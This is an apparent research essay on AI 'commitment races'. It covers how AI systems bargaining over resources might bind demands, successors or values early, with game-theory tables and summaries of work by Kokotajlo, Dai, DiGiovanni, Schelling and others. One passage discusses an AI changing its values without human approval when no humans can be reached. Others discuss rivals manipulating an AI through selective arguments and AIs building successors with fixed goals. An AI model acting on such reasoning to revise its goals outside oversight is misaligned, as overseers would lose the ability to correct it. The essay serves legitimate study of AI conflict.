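Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, rejects the idea that researchers know how a rational agent should behave and only have to get AI systems to do it, an impression Kokotajlo's first reply might leave. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says that others who worked on it seem to have got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai does not know how to extend that reasoning to other cases or build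 it into a decision theory, even an informal one.

He also finds it plausible that no rule ends the races and everyone tries to win them as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky answered that he too saw a structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have, to rule out proposals he considered naive, and did not claim to have derived the solution from first principles.

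Given that concession, the objection gives good reason to think a capable agent would not simply hand 9 units to whoever commits first, but much less reason to think that agents with different beliefs and standards would end up with compatible policies.

### Reasons for optimism

Kokotajlo later became more hopeful than *The Commitment Races problem* might suggest. He argued that agents have an incentive to bully when most potential victims will give in, but an incentive not to when many of them have defences, because a bully then wastes resources on fights and the others may join forces against it.

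In the ten-unit game, a bully's payoff depends heavily on its mix of victims. Suppose the bully demands 9 units from everyone. Some victims accept any demand, and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. A fair demand would bring the bully 5 units every time.

| Share that accept anything | Bully's average if the rest follow the rule | How rarely the rest must accept to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 56% |
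| 10% | 5.4 | 51% |
| 30% | 6.2 | 37% |
| 50% | 7.0 | 11% |

Yudkowsky's rule makes bullying only slightly unprofitable, so a demand for 9 becomes worthwhile if even a few agents accept anything. The other agents can make it unprofitable again by refusing more often, but they lose more by doing so. Once more than five agents in nine accept anything, the rest can't deter the bully even by refusing every time.

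Kokotajlo expects pushovers to be uncommon among realistic agents. An agent won't start out as a consequentialist in his narrow sense unless somebody deliberately builds it that way, and evolution or learning will probably have given it some defences. He also thinks an agent that comes to understand commitment races has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, so agents should tend to leave that state rather than drift into it.

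One defence would be a constraint against being exploited. The AI would check each option with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and avoid any option it marks as submitting to exploitation. A rival with a copy of the AI could search for a trick that the classifier misses. Kokotajlo replies that the classifier could treat the results of such a search as exploitation too, so the AI would be vulnerable mainly when it didn't know that the rival had a copy. He also suggests learning from history. In some cultures, breaking an oath meant losing a great deal of status, so people could bind themselves by oath much as software might bind itself, and ideas of fairness developed that let people with different interests get along without rewarding bullies.

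Dai doubted that people are a good model. Many give in to threats that nobody can back up, such as hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learned about threats from people, or deferred to them, might do no better. Kokotajlo answered that human society still mostly functions. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most places because governments suppress it. Dai thought that exploitation by superintelligences could be much worse than anything people do now. Human exploiters need their victims alive and not too rebellious, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its values and let that AI take over.

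Kokotajlo conceded that an AI that deferred to people would handle threats about as well as they do, and he thought this was one of the more likely ways a disastrous conflict could come about. An AI that learned from people without deferring to them could in principle become better than them at handling threats. He still expected AI systems to cooperate better than people, but he thought the risk was high enough to keep it among his main priorities.

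Another critic argued that bargaining tricks will matter less than strength. A threat can't make someone give up more than the harm threatened, so a weak agent can extract little by threats and a much stronger one has little need of them. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be true on Earth if one AI became far more powerful than everyone else. The problem would remain between agents of similar strength, such as the two systems in the land dispute.

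### Commitments that nobody sees

A rival can't adapt to a commitment it never learns of. So a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold to avoid seeing his opponent throw away the steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither gains by throwing away the wheel. A critic of Kokotajlo's argument added that each driver could also carry a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Both would then be playing ordinary Chicken again, still without a reason to commit.

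Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment. The driver binds himself to act on what he already believes, and hopes that the other driver will see the blindfold and adjust. The blindfold keeps him from seeing the other driver, but the other driver may still see him. Whether to add the scanner depends on what each driver expects the other to do, and if both guess wrong they can crash, as in the ten-unit game.

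Updateless agents face the same problem even if they can see each other's demands. DiGiovanni points out that if two agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are in effect playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each will hold firm to the extent that it expects the other to yield, and they may not start with the same expectations.

Even a small chance of misreading a commitment can matter, as the economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 for games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. Suppose an agent can fortify its land, which reduces its payoff by 1 whatever happens, and a rival then chooses whether to settle nearby. The agent's payoff is listed first.

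| | Rival stays away | Rival settles |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fortifies** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent does not fortify** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the rival sees the land clearly, the agent fortifies it, the rival stays away, and the agent gets 5. Without fortifications, the rival would settle and the agent would get 4. Now suppose the rival misreads what it sees 1% of the time, and both sides are certain that the agent will fortify. A rival that sees no fortifications will conclude that it has misread the scene and stay away anyway. The agent can then save the expense of fortifying and get 6, so both sides were wrong to be certain that it would fortify. If neither player randomizes, the only stable outcome is the one in which the agent does not fortify and the rival settles, just as if they had moved at the same time, so the agent loses the advantage of moving first.

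Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage survives if the players may randomise. In the example, the agent can fortify 99% of the time. When the rival sees no fortifications, it is then as likely to have misread as to be right, so it is indifferent between its options and can settle about half the time. That is just often enough that the agent does not prefer to save the expense of fortifying, and the agent averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. The bad outcome also remains stable, so misreading makes the advantage uncertain but does not eliminate it.

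Bagwell's result is weaker in Chicken, where holding firm is already the best response to a rival that yields. A first mover that commits can still win when observation is imperfect. But moving first no longer guarantees a win, because there is now also a stable outcome in which the second player always commits and treats any sign of the first player's commitment as a misreading, so the first player yields.

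*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it simulates the others and before it has used so much computing power on its decision that they can no longer simulate it. The post proposes that each side choose its share of a pie without looking at the other's choice, with clashes limited in advance.

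In the post's example, both sides commit to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. This second step makes it risky to demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. If both end up with x%, then x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so each keeps 47%. More generally, when both sides demand D%, each keeps 200 − 3D. A small overlap does limited damage, but the damage grows quickly. Two demands of 55% leave each side with 35%, and two demands of about 67% leave nothing.

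Within days the author was less sure. On 13 April he put the chance that the solution worked at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later he described a flaw that he called possibly fatal. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, yielding to any rival that had bound itself before learning of the exception. This would help the agent when it met such rivals, and it would not create more of them, since the exception excludes any rival that bound itself because of it. But if agents adopt the exception, a rival that blindly binds itself to a huge demand still wins, as long as it does not know it will win. The author then claimed only that his scheme might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

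### Evidence from experiments

Experiments offer little direct evidence about any of this. In ultimatum games, people often turn down low offers at a cost to themselves, which is the kind of behaviour Yudkowsky's argument relies on. Chlass and Miettinen's experiment let only one side bind itself, so there was no race to commit. One participant in the debate over Kokotajlo's post recalled groups that ended up permanently punishing each other because they were trying to coordinate on slightly different principles. Some of them had been trying to follow ideas from this field. The account is only an anecdote, but it closely resembles Kokotajlo's example of two AIs with different definitions of bullying.

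No published experiment appears to have let AI systems choose when to bind themselves irrevocably. A test would need software that enforces each demand, because a language model can announce a commitment in one message and abandon it in the next. It would also need some benefit from waiting, such as better information about what the parties are dividing. Experimenters could then vary how often rivals give in and whether they can see a commitment. If Yudkowsky is right, capable systems facing rivals that refuse unfair demands should learn to wait and ask for about half. Early, incompatible demands from the same systems would be evidence for Kokotajlo's worry.

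## How a bargaining commitment can fix an agent's values

Even if AI systems race to make early demands, that alone would not fix anyone's values. An AI that binds itself to claim most of the land can still spend years deciding what to do with it. The race would cause value lock-in only if it also pushed the AI to settle its ethical views, and no published work seems to fully explain how this would happen. Economists have shown why someone might gain by handing decisions to an agent with different goals, and Macé and colleagues have considered when an agent would stop reconsidering its plans. Neither group studied morally uncertain agents, so applying their results to such agents is an extrapolation.

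### Four things an agent can bind

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. In its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments. Commitments differ in how much they leave open. In the land dispute, the AI could fix any of four things.

| What the AI binds | Example | What reflection can still change |
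|---|---|---|
| A share of resources | It will accept no less than 60% of the land | How it uses the land |
| A line it will not cross | It will never agree to a deal that lets anyone cage canaries | Everything else it wants |
| A goal | It will always rank outcomes by Kagan's view | Only the means it chooses |
| A procedure for revising its goals | Once a year it will hear new arguments and reset its confidence in each theory | Its goals, as far as the procedure allows |

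A bargaining commitment can fix part of an agent's ethics even if the agent thinks of it as a bargaining rule. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs commit to punishing bullies. Neither is trying to settle a moral question, but each has to define bullying, and its definition is a view about fairness that it can no longer revise.

A principle also strengthens a demand by giving the agent something more to lose if it backs down. In Schelling's example, a government that has always refused to recognise regimes imposed by force ties its demand to that policy. Giving in would discredit the policy as well as lose the point at issue, so the other side can believe that the government would rather have no deal. If the government later doubted the principle, it would have to choose between acting on its doubts and keeping its bargaining position.

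A procedure for revising goals leaves the most room for later change, but it can fail in unforeseen ways. DiGiovanni imagines developers who want to keep their AI from drifting and therefore forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a change, so the rule would permanently block the careful revision it was meant to allow. He suggests that the developers could make an exception for changes meant to make conflict less harmful, if the AI cannot reach any humans.

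### Moral confidence inside a bargaining policy

An agent's bargaining position can build in its current ethics without mentioning ethics. Suppose twenty canaries live on the disputed land and a fight would kill them all. As in the flooded mine, this is a loss of 5 on Kagan's view and 20 on Singer's. If the AI gives way, it loses land that could have supported one giraffe, a loss of 1 on both views. If it holds firm and the rival yields, it loses nothing. Neither side can see the other's choice in time to react.

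With 60% confidence in Kagan's view, the AI puts the loss from a fight at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. Holding firm is better if the chance that the rival also holds firm is below 1 in 11. This threshold depends on the AI's confidence in Kagan's view.

| Confidence in Kagan's view / Singer's view | Loss from a fight | AI holds firm if the chance of a firm rival is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 5 | 20% |
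| 60% / 40% | 11 | 9.1% |
| 40% / 60% | 14 | 7.1% |
| 0% / 100% | 20 | 5% |

If the chance of a firm rival is 8%, the AI holds firm today, since it expects to lose 0.88 by doing so and 1 by giving way. If a year of reflection reversed its confidence, it would expect to lose 1.12 by holding firm, so it would prefer to give way. But if it had committed today to holding firm, it would have to run a risk that it now considered too great, because its commitment about land would also have bound it to its old judgement about canaries.

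An updateless agent chooses its whole policy by its earlier beliefs, but it can still avoid this mistake, because the policy can include instructions for what to do after further thought. For example, the agent could commit to holding firm unless its confidence in Singer's view passes 50%. By the agent's current beliefs, this is better than holding firm regardless, provided that no rival exploits the exception. However, the agent can only write instructions for conclusions that it can imagine reaching.

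Whether the agent wants to bind its later self also depends on what the 60/40 split represents. If it is a belief about which theory is true, reflection provides evidence, and the agent wants its later self to act on it. But the agent may not think either theory is true and may simply care about the aims of both in those proportions. It would then see a later self that cared only about the aims of Singer's view as having the wrong goals, and would want a policy that stopped that self from acting on them. Such an agent could lock in its values even without a rival, though a race would give it less time to consider whether it really wanted to.

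The formula for choosing an updateless policy takes the value of each outcome as given, so it doesn't determine whether committing to a policy also fixes the agent's values. Macé and colleagues let their agents revise the probabilities in the formula, but not the values, when the agents think of a new possibility.

### Reasons to stop reconsidering

An open-minded agent, in the sense that Macé and colleagues use, reconsiders its policy when it thinks of something it had missed. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent might nevertheless choose to close its mind, and they think that at least one of three conditions must hold for it to want to:

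- Staying open-minded takes more computation than following a settled plan.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not endorse now.
- Others respond differently to a closed-minded agent. They may, for example, find a settled policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

The list is meant as a starting point for a fuller treatment. It gives conditions that would have to hold for an agent to want to close its mind, but an agent that met one of them might still have better reasons to stay open.

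Of these, limited computation seems the least likely to lock in an agent's values. An AI that had to bargain in a hurry might adopt a rough ethical view to save time, but it could resume its moral reasoning after reaching a deal.

Predictability matters more in a race, where the rival has to believe the commitment. Schelling noted that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a buyer who wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000 should make it true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The seller would be convinced, but the buyer would be no better off, because the house would now be worth only $16,000 to him. The $5,000 bet is better because it changes what the buyer will do without changing what he wants.

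An AI that changed its values to win the land would be doing something like moving the business. Its changed self would use the land for something else, so the land may not be worth winning by the AI's original values.

Yet changing what one wants can be more convincing than restricting what one does. Schelling wrote that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. If a rival reads the AI's code and finds that the AI is still unsure about canaries, the rival may wait for its resolve to weaken. The rival would have no reason to wait if the AI's values could not change. Rivals may also find it easier to check an AI's goal than to check what it would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni raises as a research question whether developers could use a verifiable change of goal to show that their AI won't bargain more aggressively.

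But a simple rule is usually easier to predict than a fixed goal. Any rival can simulate "accept no less than 60%", whatever the AI thinks about canaries, whereas an AI that pursued Kagan's view might act in ways that few rivals could foresee. A fixed goal is more useful mainly when the rival has to predict what the AI will do in situations that no simple rule covers.

### Moral argument as a lever

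The remaining condition is that the agent fears acquiring preferences it does not endorse, and a rival can give it good reason for this fear. Schelling described how a negotiator can use argument to free an opponent from a commitment, by showing the opponent that he is not really committed or that he has miscalculated what the commitment requires. For instance, if a union has committed itself to wages that follow productivity, the employer can show that "productivity" has several meanings. The union's members will then be unable to tell whether their officials have kept the commitment, and it will lose much of its force.

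Macé and colleagues found a similar weakness in open-minded agents. In one version of their game of Chicken, the AI plans to hold firm whatever happens, and it has never considered that some rivals might do the same. An ordinary rival would normally yield, but it can instead hold firm on purpose so that the AI thinks of the stubborn type, decides it may be facing one, and gives way. It was reasonable for the AI to consider this possibility, but doing so left it worse off. They show that an agent cannot always both protect itself from such losses and follow the policy that its improved understanding recommends. They would accept some exploitation to follow that policy.

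They applied this to possibilities the agent had overlooked. A rival could try the same thing with ethical arguments, although they do not discuss that case. In the canary example, with an 8% chance of a firm rival, the AI gives way once its confidence in Singer's view passes 50%, so the rival has to raise that confidence by only a little over ten percentage points. It can do this without lying, by looking for good arguments on both sides and passing on only the ones that support Singer's view. If the AI knows this, it can allow for what the rival left out, but it can't sensibly dismiss a sound argument just because a rival found it.

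The AI could defend itself by refusing to let any argument change its confidence, but that would lock in the 60/40 split, which is more than the problem requires. It could instead commit to a demand and let arguments affect only how it uses whatever land it gets, so that the rival would gain nothing in the dispute by persuading it. Or it could set aside the rival's arguments until they had reached a settlement. The danger of manipulation therefore gives an agent a good reason to shield its bargaining position from argument, but a reason to shield its values only if it cannot separate the two.

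### Successors with fixed goals

An agent can also bind itself by putting someone else in charge. That person may have instructions that are hard to change, like the buyer whose directors cannot meet for months. Schelling noted that the person in charge may also have his own reasons to be firm. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

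DiGiovanni describes a race in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, and in the meantime both may lock in the demand. Together, their successors will then claim 120% of the resource. Each AI could have told its successor to back down if it met an incompatible demand, but it might have feared that its rival would exploit this exception.

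Here the AIs fix only a demand, and their successors could still be as uncertain about ethics as they are. This case leads to value lock-in only if an AI also has a reason to give its successor a fixed goal.

Economists have found such a reason in how firms use managers. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, began with Schelling's remark that extortionists may employ sadists, because victims will believe that a sadist would carry out a threat even when it brought no profit. More generally, Vickers argued, a person may prefer the results when someone with different preferences makes the decisions. In his example, a firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it does, the monopolist will earn more by accommodating it than by fighting a price war, so the firm can safely enter. But if the monopolist's managers would rather fight, perhaps because they care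 about market share, the firm stays out, and the monopolist earns more than it would have with managers who cared only about profit.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied what happens when both sides do this. Two owners each hire a manager to maximise a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue, and each owner chooses the weights. The managers learn each other's incentives and then decide how much to produce. A manager who cares about sales produces more, and a rival manager who knows this produces less.

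Suppose the price starts at 40 and falls by 1 for every unit the firms sell, and each unit costs 10 to make. In equilibrium, both owners give profit a weight of 0.4 and sales revenue a weight of 0.6. This has the same effect as telling the managers that a unit costs only 4. The table gives the first owner's profit, then the second's.

| | Second manager pursues profit | Second manager also pursues sales |
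|---|---|---|
| **First manager pursues profit** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **First manager also pursues sales** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Each owner earns more by giving his manager the distorted goal, whatever the other owner does, but both earn less when both do it than when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the pressure is in one way worse than in Chicken, because an owner who learns that the rival manager pursues sales still gains by distorting his own manager's goal rather than yielding.

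The model also explains why an owner might give a manager a goal rather than an order. If owners knew the state of the market in advance, they could tell their managers how much to make, and Fershtman and Judd concede that the result would then be much less plausible. Owners who write the contract before they know market conditions need a manager who can respond to those conditions. An AI that sends a successor into negotiations it cannot foresee is in a similar position, because a fixed demand may turn out to be absurd, while a successor with a goal can work out what to demand.

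Combined with the canary example, this suggests how a bargainer might come to favour moral certainty. The AI with a 60/40 split gives way if the chance of a firm rival is above about 9%. A successor certain of Kagan's view would hold firm at any chance up to 20%. If the rival knew this, it would have more reason to yield, so the AI could gain land by building a successor surer about ethics than itself. With different stakes, a convinced follower of Singer's view might be the tougher bargainer. In either case, the AI would be choosing its successor's ethics for a reason unrelated to which theory was right.

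An AI that hands everything over to a successor differs from a firm in who controls the winnings. The owners in the model care only about profit throughout and collect it themselves, so the manager's concern for sales never affects how they spend it. The AI's successor will use the land as well as bargain for it, so the goal it was given for bargaining could also decide how the land is used. The AI could instead copy the owners by keeping control. It would send out a delegate with a fixed goal, take over the land the delegate won, and then shut the delegate down. This works only if the rival can't persuade the AI to recall its delegate partway through, just as the buyer's bet fails if the seller can talk to the third party.

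Other results from the model also weaken the analogy. When the firms' costs are uncertain and unrelated, owners distort their managers' goals less, because the right distortion is harder to choose in advance. The distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. So an AI with many rivals, or with little idea of what its successor will face, may gain little from changing the successor's goals. If the firms compete on price and sell slightly different products, each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high. The rival then raises its prices too, and both firms earn more than if their managers pursued profit alone.

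DiGiovanni's agenda includes a proposal to make conflict less harmful by changing a successor's goals. The builder gives the successor an additional "surrogate goal" that it cares about slightly more than the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor should then threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat would damage nothing the builder cared about. The change is meant to be harmless, but the agenda reports an argument that it works only if the agent makes it before any other bargaining commitment, which would put the agent under pressure to change its goals early.

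Even so, the agent may be able to bind its conduct without changing what it wants, as the buyer does with the bet. DiGiovanni notes that it could get the same protection by adopting a policy of giving in to threats against the surrogate as often as it would to equally credible threats against its real goal.

### Disputes that an agent cannot settle by dividing

An agent can claim a share without deciding how to use it. Kagan's and Singer's views imply different uses for the land, but more land is better on both, so the AI can bind itself to a demand and go on thinking about ethics. In the canary example, both theories favour holding firm if the chance of a firm rival is below 5%, and both favour giving way if it is above 20%. Between those figures, the AI's willingness to fight depends on its ethics, so its commitment rests on a moral judgement that might later change.

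Some disputes are harder to divide than others. Schelling compared two pairs of neighbours. The first pair would benefit from a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of them, so they can share the bill. The second pair would like their children to have a scout troop. The troop needs one leader for ten hours a week, and each neighbour thinks it worth only eight hours of his own time. Unless one can pay the other to lead it or do his gardening in return, they may never have a troop.

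The question of whether anyone may cage canaries is more like the scout troop case than the ditch case. If the AI cared only about canaries on its own land, it could let the rival do as it liked elsewhere. But if it thinks caging is wrong wherever it happens, drawing a boundary doesn't resolve the disagreement, and committing to a position on the question means committing to an ethical view.

The rival could compensate the AI for letting it cage canaries. Suppose it offers extra land that could support two giraffes, and the caging is as bad as the death of four canaries. The AI would gain 2 on either view, but it would lose 1 on Kagan's view and 4 on Singer's, so it should accept on Kagan's view and refuse on Singer's. If the AI has 60% confidence in Kagan's view and 40% in Singer's, it puts the loss at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and narrowly refuses. It would accept if its confidence in Kagan's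 view were above two thirds. Compensation makes a deal possible, but the AI has to compare canaries with land to judge the offer, and a permanent deal fixes that comparison.

The problem is clearest when the parties are dividing control over future values. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. The agents can't leave the question of ethics until after they bargain, because they are bargaining over values.

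An AI in this position could still try to commit to a procedure instead of a goal. It could demand that half of the successor's values be whatever the AI would conclude after another year of reflection. This would protect its share without fixing which values the share contained. But the rival would be agreeing to values it could not inspect and might later regret, such as a strong concern for canaries. It would have reason to refuse until the AI named its values, and the AI would then have to either give up some of its share or decide early.

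## What is lost by committing before reflection ends

An AI that has to commit to a set of values to get a deal may commit to the wrong ones. How much it loses depends on how unsure it was and how much further thought would have helped. A small model with invented figures illustrates this.

### Fixing a share and fixing its use

Suppose one of two theories, A and B, is true, and the AI has confidence p in A, where p is at least one half, and 1 − p in B. Land has full value if the AI uses it for the true theory and no value otherwise. If the AI commits now, it gets a share E of the land. If it finishes reflecting first, it gets a smaller share L, because its rival will have committed in the meantime. Reflection identifies the true theory with probability r.

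The table compares three options when E is 0.6, L is 0.4, p is 0.6 and r is 0.9.

| Option | What the AI does | Expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | Claims its share now and binds itself to use it as theory A recommends | E × p | 0.36 |
| Wait | Reflects first, then takes what its rival has left | L × r | 0.36 |
| Fix only the share | Claims its share now and decides how to use it after reflecting | E × r | 0.54 |

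Fixing everything gets the AI more land than waiting, but makes it more likely to misuse that land, and with these figures the two effects cancel out. Fixing only its share gets it the extra land without the added risk of misuse.

The result changes with the AI's confidence in theory A.

| Confidence in A | Fix everything | Wait | Fix only the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
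| 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Fixing everything beats waiting only if p is above Lr/E, which is 0.6 here. So the pressure to lock in values is weakest on the most uncertain agents, which are the main concern in discussions of commitment races. An AI split evenly between the theories would rather lose a third of its land than bind itself to either theory. But its uncertainty doesn't make it slower to claim land, because E × r does not depend on p.

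Fixing only the share is better than fixing both the share and the use whenever reflection helps, that is, whenever r is greater than p. The AI would even accept less land to keep its use open. At 60% confidence, any share above 0.40 with the use left open is better than a share of 0.60 with the use fixed. At 80% confidence, the open share would have to be above 0.53 to be better.

Early claims can also clash, as in the ten-unit game. If a clash happens with probability c and leaves the AI with nothing, each early option loses a fraction c of its expected value.

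| Chance of a clash | Fix everything | Wait | Fix only the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 33% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Leaving the use open does not prevent a clash, so the AI does best to wait once the risk of a clash passes one third. The table may also undervalue waiting, since it assumes that the rival always takes the larger share when the AI waits. In the ten-unit game with a demand of 6, the rival commits only 20% of the time, and an agent that waits gets 4.8 units on average. At that average, waiting would be worth 0.43, the same as fixing only the share, while fixing everything would be worth 0.29.

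### The value of learning before choosing

The comparison depends on r being greater than p, and we have a general reason to expect that reflection won't make an agent's choices worse on average. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent acting alone never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. He was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had made a closely related argument in 1931.

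The land dispute illustrates the proof. Suppose that confidence in theory A is 60% and that reflection is right 90% of the time whichever theory is true. There are then four possible cases.

| | A is true | B is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflection favours A** | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| **Reflection favours B** | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Without reflecting, the AI must choose the same use for the land in both rows. Theory A's use is right with probability 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, and theory B's with probability 0.40. After reflecting, the AI can choose the better use in each row, which is right with probability 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90. Choosing the best option in each row is never worse than choosing one option for all rows. In symbols, Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), where f(j, k) is the probability of observation k times the value of choice j given that observation.

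The proof also explains what a very confident agent should do. An AI that is 95% confident in theory A should treat reflection that is 90% reliable as evidence, not as a verdict. If reflection then favoured B, the AI should still think A more likely, by 0.095 to 0.045. It would keep to A and be right 95% of the time, so its r never falls below its p, and fixing everything before reflecting would not make it more likely to be right.

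In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow examine the conditions of Good's theorem. The agent must lose nothing by observing, including opportunities, and observing must not affect anything on which the success of its choice depends. An AI that waits in a commitment race violates the first condition, because it loses land by waiting, and it may violate the second if its rival reacts to what it learns. Ahmed and Salow would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". An AI that fixes only its share of the land follows this advice, because its use of the land still depends on which theory reflection supports.

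Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar choice about whether to develop natural land when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain and development cannot be reversed. An owner who preserves the land for now can still choose either option after learning more. Quasi-option value is the economists' term for the expected gain from being able to learn before making an irreversible decision. For the AI's decision about how to use its share, this value is E(r − p), or 0.18.

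*Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If reflection taught the AI nothing, r would equal p, and fixing only the share would be no better than fixing everything. A landowner who waits usually keeps the land, whereas the AI loses some to its rival.

### When rivals respond to what an agent learns

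More information can hurt an agent if others change their behaviour because of it, as in the ten-unit game. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms deciding how much to produce. In the market from the example about managers, firms that choose at the same time each make 10 units and earn 100.

If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm can make 15 units, knowing that the second will respond with 7.5. The first firm then earns 112.5 and the second only 56.25. The second firm might want to ignore what it has seen and make 10 units anyway, but then it would earn only 50. The first firm knows this, so a promise to ignore the information would not be credible.

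The example doesn't contradict Good's proof, which treats the world as fixed. In the land dispute, that means the AI's decision to reflect doesn't change the chances in the four cases. But the second firm's decision to look changes what the first firm does. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that it is misleading to compare the outcomes of two different games, one with the information and one without. When he embedded both in a single larger game, a player whose information alone improved could not be worse off in equilibrium. In the example, if the second firm looked in secret, the first would still make 10 units, and the second would lose nothing by looking.

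Information can benefit every player in a game, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples of each in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*.

The subject of the information therefore matters for a morally uncertain AI. Learning of a rival's commitment can weaken the AI's position. But if the AI has already claimed its share and the rival cares only about its own land, learning whether canaries count as much as giraffes need not affect the rival, and the AI can reflect almost as safely as if it were alone.

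But the rival may care what the AI does with its land. Suppose it would accept a claim tied to theory A but might fight an AI that could later adopt theory B. Fixing only the share is then better than fixing everything as long as the chance of a fight is below 1 − p/r, which is one third at 60% confidence and one ninth at 80%. The AI's uncertainty would give its rival a reason to fight, and a fairly confident AI might prefer to lock in its values.

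### Cases the model leaves out

Sometimes the AI can't claim a share without declaring a goal, as when two agents bargain over the values of a shared successor. It must then either fix all its values now or wait. With the figures above, it fixes them if it is more than 60% confident. The threshold is lower if it would lose more land by waiting.

The model also assumes that both theories put the same value on the land. If theory B values it three times as much, an AI that is evenly split and maximises expected choiceworthiness gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.90 by binding itself to B now, but only 0.72 by waiting. The most uncertain agent is now under pressure to lock in its values, and it adopts the theory with the larger stakes, which need not be the more credible one. Fixing only its share of the land is still best, at 1.08.

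Using land for the wrong theory may also be much worse, or much better, than wasting it. In population ethics, which asks how to value the creation of new lives, totalists add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. A world full of lives just below the threshold could be wonderful to a totalist and disastrous to a critical-level theorist. If land used for the wrong theory does as much harm as land used for the right one does good, the value of fixing everything falls from 0.36 to 0.12, and the value of fixing only the share falls from 0.54 to 0.48.

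In the flooded mine, by contrast, blocking neither shaft achieved 90% of the best result on both Kagan's view and Singer's. If the AI could find an equally good compromise over the land, it could commit to that compromise at once and expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, as much as it would get by reflecting. So it loses little by committing early if its theories are close enough to allow a good compromise.

An AI that acts on its most credible theory treats theory A as true, even if A is only slightly more credible than the alternatives. It values fixing everything at 0.60 and fixing only the share at 0.54, since there is a 10% chance that reflection would mistakenly lead it to use the land for B. It therefore locks in its values as readily at 51% confidence as at 99%. A defender of the rule could reply that the AI should finish its inquiry before applying the rule, but a rival might not give it time.

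A moral parliament would be harder to rush into an early commitment. Suppose an early deal split the land between the theories in proportion to the AI's confidence, so that A's delegates got 0.36 of the total and B's got 0.24. If each side is sure of its own theory, it expects reflection to come out in its favour 90% of the time. Both sides then value waiting at 0.36, and claiming the land now but settling its use later at 0.54. B's delegates would rather wait than accept the split, A's would be indifferent between the two, and both would prefer to claim now and settle the use later.

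### Reflection that misleads

Reflection can also leave an agent with worse values than it started with. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes several ways this could happen. People might adopt different values depending on the order in which they encounter arguments, or be persuaded by arguments that exploit quirks of their minds. They might find reflection so strange that they impulsively lock in some values to end it. Attackers might simulate someone's reflection to steer its result.

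In the model, an attacker that favours theory B pushes the AI towards it with probability m, whether or not B is true. An AI that has 60% confidence in theory A and fully trusts the result of reflection does better by reflecting unless m is above 60%. At 80% confidence, it does better by reflecting only if m is below about one in seven. An AI that suspects an attack can discount the result, but it then also learns less from reflection when there is no attack.

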